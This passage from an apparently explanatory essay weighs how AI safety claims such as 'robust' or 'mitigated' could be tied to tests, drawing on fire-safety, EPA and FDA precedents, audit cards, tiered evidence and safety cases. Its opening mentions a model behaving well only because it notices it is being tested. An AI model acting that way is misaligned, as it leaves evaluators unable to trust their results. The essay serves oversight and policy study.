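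Experts can catch the second error by checking whether the flagged answers would work. Nobody has an equally simple way to correct for a model that behaves well because it has noticed it is being tested. Existing tests are therefore probably good enough to define "robust" for attacks by outsiders, where the attacker causes the failure and the model has less reason to behave differently in a test. They are not good enough to define "mitigated" for a model that may have hidden aims.

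### Training for the test

When a word is defined by a test, companies have a reason to improve the score rather than what the score was meant to represent. For example, California's earlier flammability standard for furniture exposed upholstery foam to a small open flame, and manufacturers could pass by adding flame-retardant chemicals. The state revised the standard in 2013 after concerns that it had increased the use of these chemicals, according to *Fire Safety*, a web page from the Polyurethane Foam Association, a trade group. The new version tests resistance to smouldering sources such as cigarettes, which the association says cause about 90% of furniture fires.

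Fire scientists had known about this problem for decades. The National Materials Advisory Board described a flame-retardant cotton padding that did well in an open-flame test but smouldered when lit with a cigarette, the most common cause of mattress fires. California changed the endpoint to address this, and Congress adopted the revised test nationwide in 2020.

An AI developer could similarly train a model on the test prompts until it refused all of them. Secret prompts and attackers who adapt make this much harder, so the easiest way to pass is to build a better safeguard. But a filter that blocked every request would still meet the 1% limit in the sample definition, so the definition also needs a limit on how many harmless requests the safeguards refuse.

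Companies can still game the word if it is left undefined. A developer that can run five different tests and report whichever result it likes has the same advantage as a disinfectant maker that repeated one test until its product passed. A fixed definition encourages companies to optimise the safeguard for the test, but this is easier to detect than selective reporting because outsiders know which test to examine.

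### Definitions that outlive their tests

ASTM withdrew the foam test, D 1692, in 1976, but more than 45 years later J. J. Keller (2022), a publisher of compliance guides, still listed it as part of a federal workplace safety rule on hydrogen. The rule allows certain insulation only if it is rated "nonburning" under a 1968 version of the test.

An AI definition could become outdated in months. Suppose a label allows at most 1% of attacks to succeed, and a model is released with a success rate of 0.5%, which doubles every three months as attackers share techniques. The model would reach the limit after three months. If the label didn't expire for six months, the rate would be 2% by then, and the label would have been wrong for half that time. The expiry date therefore has to match how fast attacks improve, which developers can't know in advance.

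Lawmakers could avoid the hydrogen rule's problem by requiring companies to use the current version of a protocol and letting a technical body update it. The label would then mean different things in different years, so it would need a version or a date. Undefined words also go out of date. A developer that called its safeguards "robust" in 2024 may have had much weaker attackers in mind than one that uses the word today, but readers can't tell that from the word alone.

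### What a definition costs

The sample definition would take a lot of work and time to apply. Its 1,400 automated attackers can send up to 140,000 messages, and testers also have to run the tasks on the unprotected model and have experts confirm the flagged answers. Most of the time would go to the human attackers. A reusable attack that takes an expert two months to find, with public information and ordinary equipment, scores 7 + 6 = 13 points. The definition requires at least 14, so the model fails if such an attack exists. The team would therefore have to search for more than two months before it could support the claim, whereas SecureBio had four days with Astra. The claim would lapse after six months.

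A developer could shorten the search by hiring more experts, or use a less demanding label. It could also release the model before passing the test, with little disadvantage beyond having to wait to use the label. A small company might never be able to afford the test and could lose customers to a larger one with equally good safeguards.

Some of this cost replaces what others already spend. As a hypothetical example, if 50 hospitals each spent $100,000 testing the same model because they couldn't tell what "robust" meant, they would spend $5 million altogether. One shared test at $2 million would be cheaper, provided that the hospitals trusted it and it covered their needs. If only five hospitals would have tested the model, the shared test would cost four times as much as it saved. Fixed definitions therefore seem most worthwhile for widely used models and for claims that many buyers need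 to check.

False claims also do harm. After the EPA demanded new evidence, most of the disinfectants sold with a claim to kill tuberculosis bacteria lost that claim or their registration, at least temporarily. Nobody knows what share of AI efficacy claims would fail a similar demand.

Companies may also avoid the defined word. Readers would be better off if a developer replaced "robust" with the number of successful attacks, but worse off if it wrote "advanced protection". If the rules also cover such synonyms, as the FDA's do with implied claims, officials must make judgements that the definition was supposed to replace.

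### Positions in between

Several proposals ask for less than fixed definitions. Each relies on some of the five premises and avoids the others.

| Proposal | Premises it accepts | What its supporters can doubt | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the protocol and leave the word undefined | People act on the words and read them differently | One definition can suit every reader | Readers have to interpret the test |
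| Use graded terms | Definitions narrow readings, and tests can sort safeguards roughly | Tests can support a single exact pass mark | Several limits to justify |
| Ban the strongest words | People act on the words and read too much into them | Tests are ready to support definitions | Companies switch to milder words |
| List separate claims | Tests can support narrow definitions | One word can summarise the results | Longer reports without an overall verdict |
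| Require a safety case | People act on the words | A test alone can justify them | Expert reviewers with time and access |

Audit cards are the simplest way to publish a protocol. Staufer and colleagues designed them after surveying 25 papers and interviewing ten specialists. A card describes who did an evaluation, what they tested and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also gives the reasons for the main choices, and their assumptions and limitations.

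The 20 existing reports they scored averaged 0.86 out of 2. The lowest average, 0.15, was for information about how evaluators were chosen and paid. Scores varied widely even within one organisation, with four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. But the scores measure only disclosure, so a report could get full marks for review by openly explaining that nobody had reviewed it. A hospital manager might still not know whether "robust" was a fair description after reading a complete audit card, though a specialist could learn a lot from one.

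Vishwarupe and colleagues would go further and restrict who may make a claim. They argue that AI safety has the usual standards of evidence backwards. A paper on image recognition normally comes with code and data that let others rerun the experiments, while a claim that a model adds no dangerous biological capability may come with a few paragraphs of prose. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to sort the evidence for each safety claim into three tiers.

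| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the authors may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Whatever the results ordinarily support |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not "mitigations adequate" |

In an invented example, a paper reports that training raised a model's refusals on a public set of dangerous prompts from 71% to 94%. Anyone can rerun that test, so the claim is public. The paper also reports that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts, a result that a confidential panel would check. It adds that 90 days of monitoring found no increase in incidents. Outsiders can't examine those monitoring records, so the paper may cite them as context but not as a reason for release.

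This proposal leaves "adequate" undefined but requires authors who use it to provide evidence that can be independently reviewed. The paperwork is modest, at several hours for a paper with many safety claims. Confidential review is harder to provide because few experts are independent enough. The pilot would handle at most five papers a year, with a panel of five to seven people who had not worked with the developers in the past five years.

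The larger weakness is that companies don't need a conference to publish a system card. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that laboratories submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of research papers, but OpenAI's "significantly more robust" and Anthropic's "somewhat likely to be mitigated" appeared in the companies' own documents, which the standard would not cover unless the companies adopted it.

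Graded terms would let developers describe a safeguard that helps but falls short, as "suppression" does for Canadian herbicides. The National Materials Advisory Board thought that imprecise fire tests could still sort materials into broad classes, though it warned of problems when legal compliance depended on a close result. The same applies to AI. In 1,400 trials, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would fail about 14 times, and one with a rate of 1.2% about 17 times. Chance alone often produces a gap of three, so the test could not reliably distinguish the two models. It would distinguish 1% from 10% almost every time. Grades that differ by a factor of ten would therefore be practical, while finer grades would suggest more precision than the test has.

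Banning the strongest words requires no test. The FDA prohibited "waterproof" on sunscreens because no sunscreen is waterproof, and a regulator could prohibit "jailbreak-proof" for the same reason. Such a ban would be easy to introduce and hard to object to on scientific grounds, but it would change very little because developers seldom make such absolute claims. Milder words such as "robust" and "mitigated" cause the difficulty in system cards, and a regulator could not ban those without taking away useful vocabulary.

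Zhu and Chang propose replacing a single pass or fail with a list of claims, specifying for each claim the possible results and the conclusion readers must not draw. For example, "executed" means that the researchers ran the protocol as planned, and readers must not conclude that the experiment succeeded. Evaluators who lack the evidence to judge a component record that they abstained. A developer could divide "mitigated" in the same way, reporting that the filter is on, that the attack success rate fell from 40% to 4%, that 4% is still above the company's limit of 1%, and that nobody tested languages other than English.

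Readers of such a list can't mistake a reduction in risk for an acceptable level of risk. But they have to combine the items themselves, and a longer list is more likely to contain a mistake. If each of five claims has 95% confidence, the confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%. The individual labels also need definitions. One of Zhu and Chang's results is "safety confirmed", which means the upper bound on the rate of a certain kind of false alarm is at most 20%. Someone who saw only the label probably wouldn't guess that it allows a rate that high.

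A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on one, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe four arguments that an AI developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to try, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. A developer that had to choose among these arguments could not use "low risk" to cover all of them. METR's disagreement with Anthropic was about which argument supported a low rating. METR accepted the rating mainly because of the models' limited capabilities.

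Safety cases suit risks that no single test can measure, but they depend on reviewers who are willing to reject them. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown for decades, and treated the work as a paper exercise. An AI safety case would be less prone to this failure if its writers had to support each measurable step, such as a claim that outsiders can't get past the safeguards, with a result from a protocol they had not written themselves.
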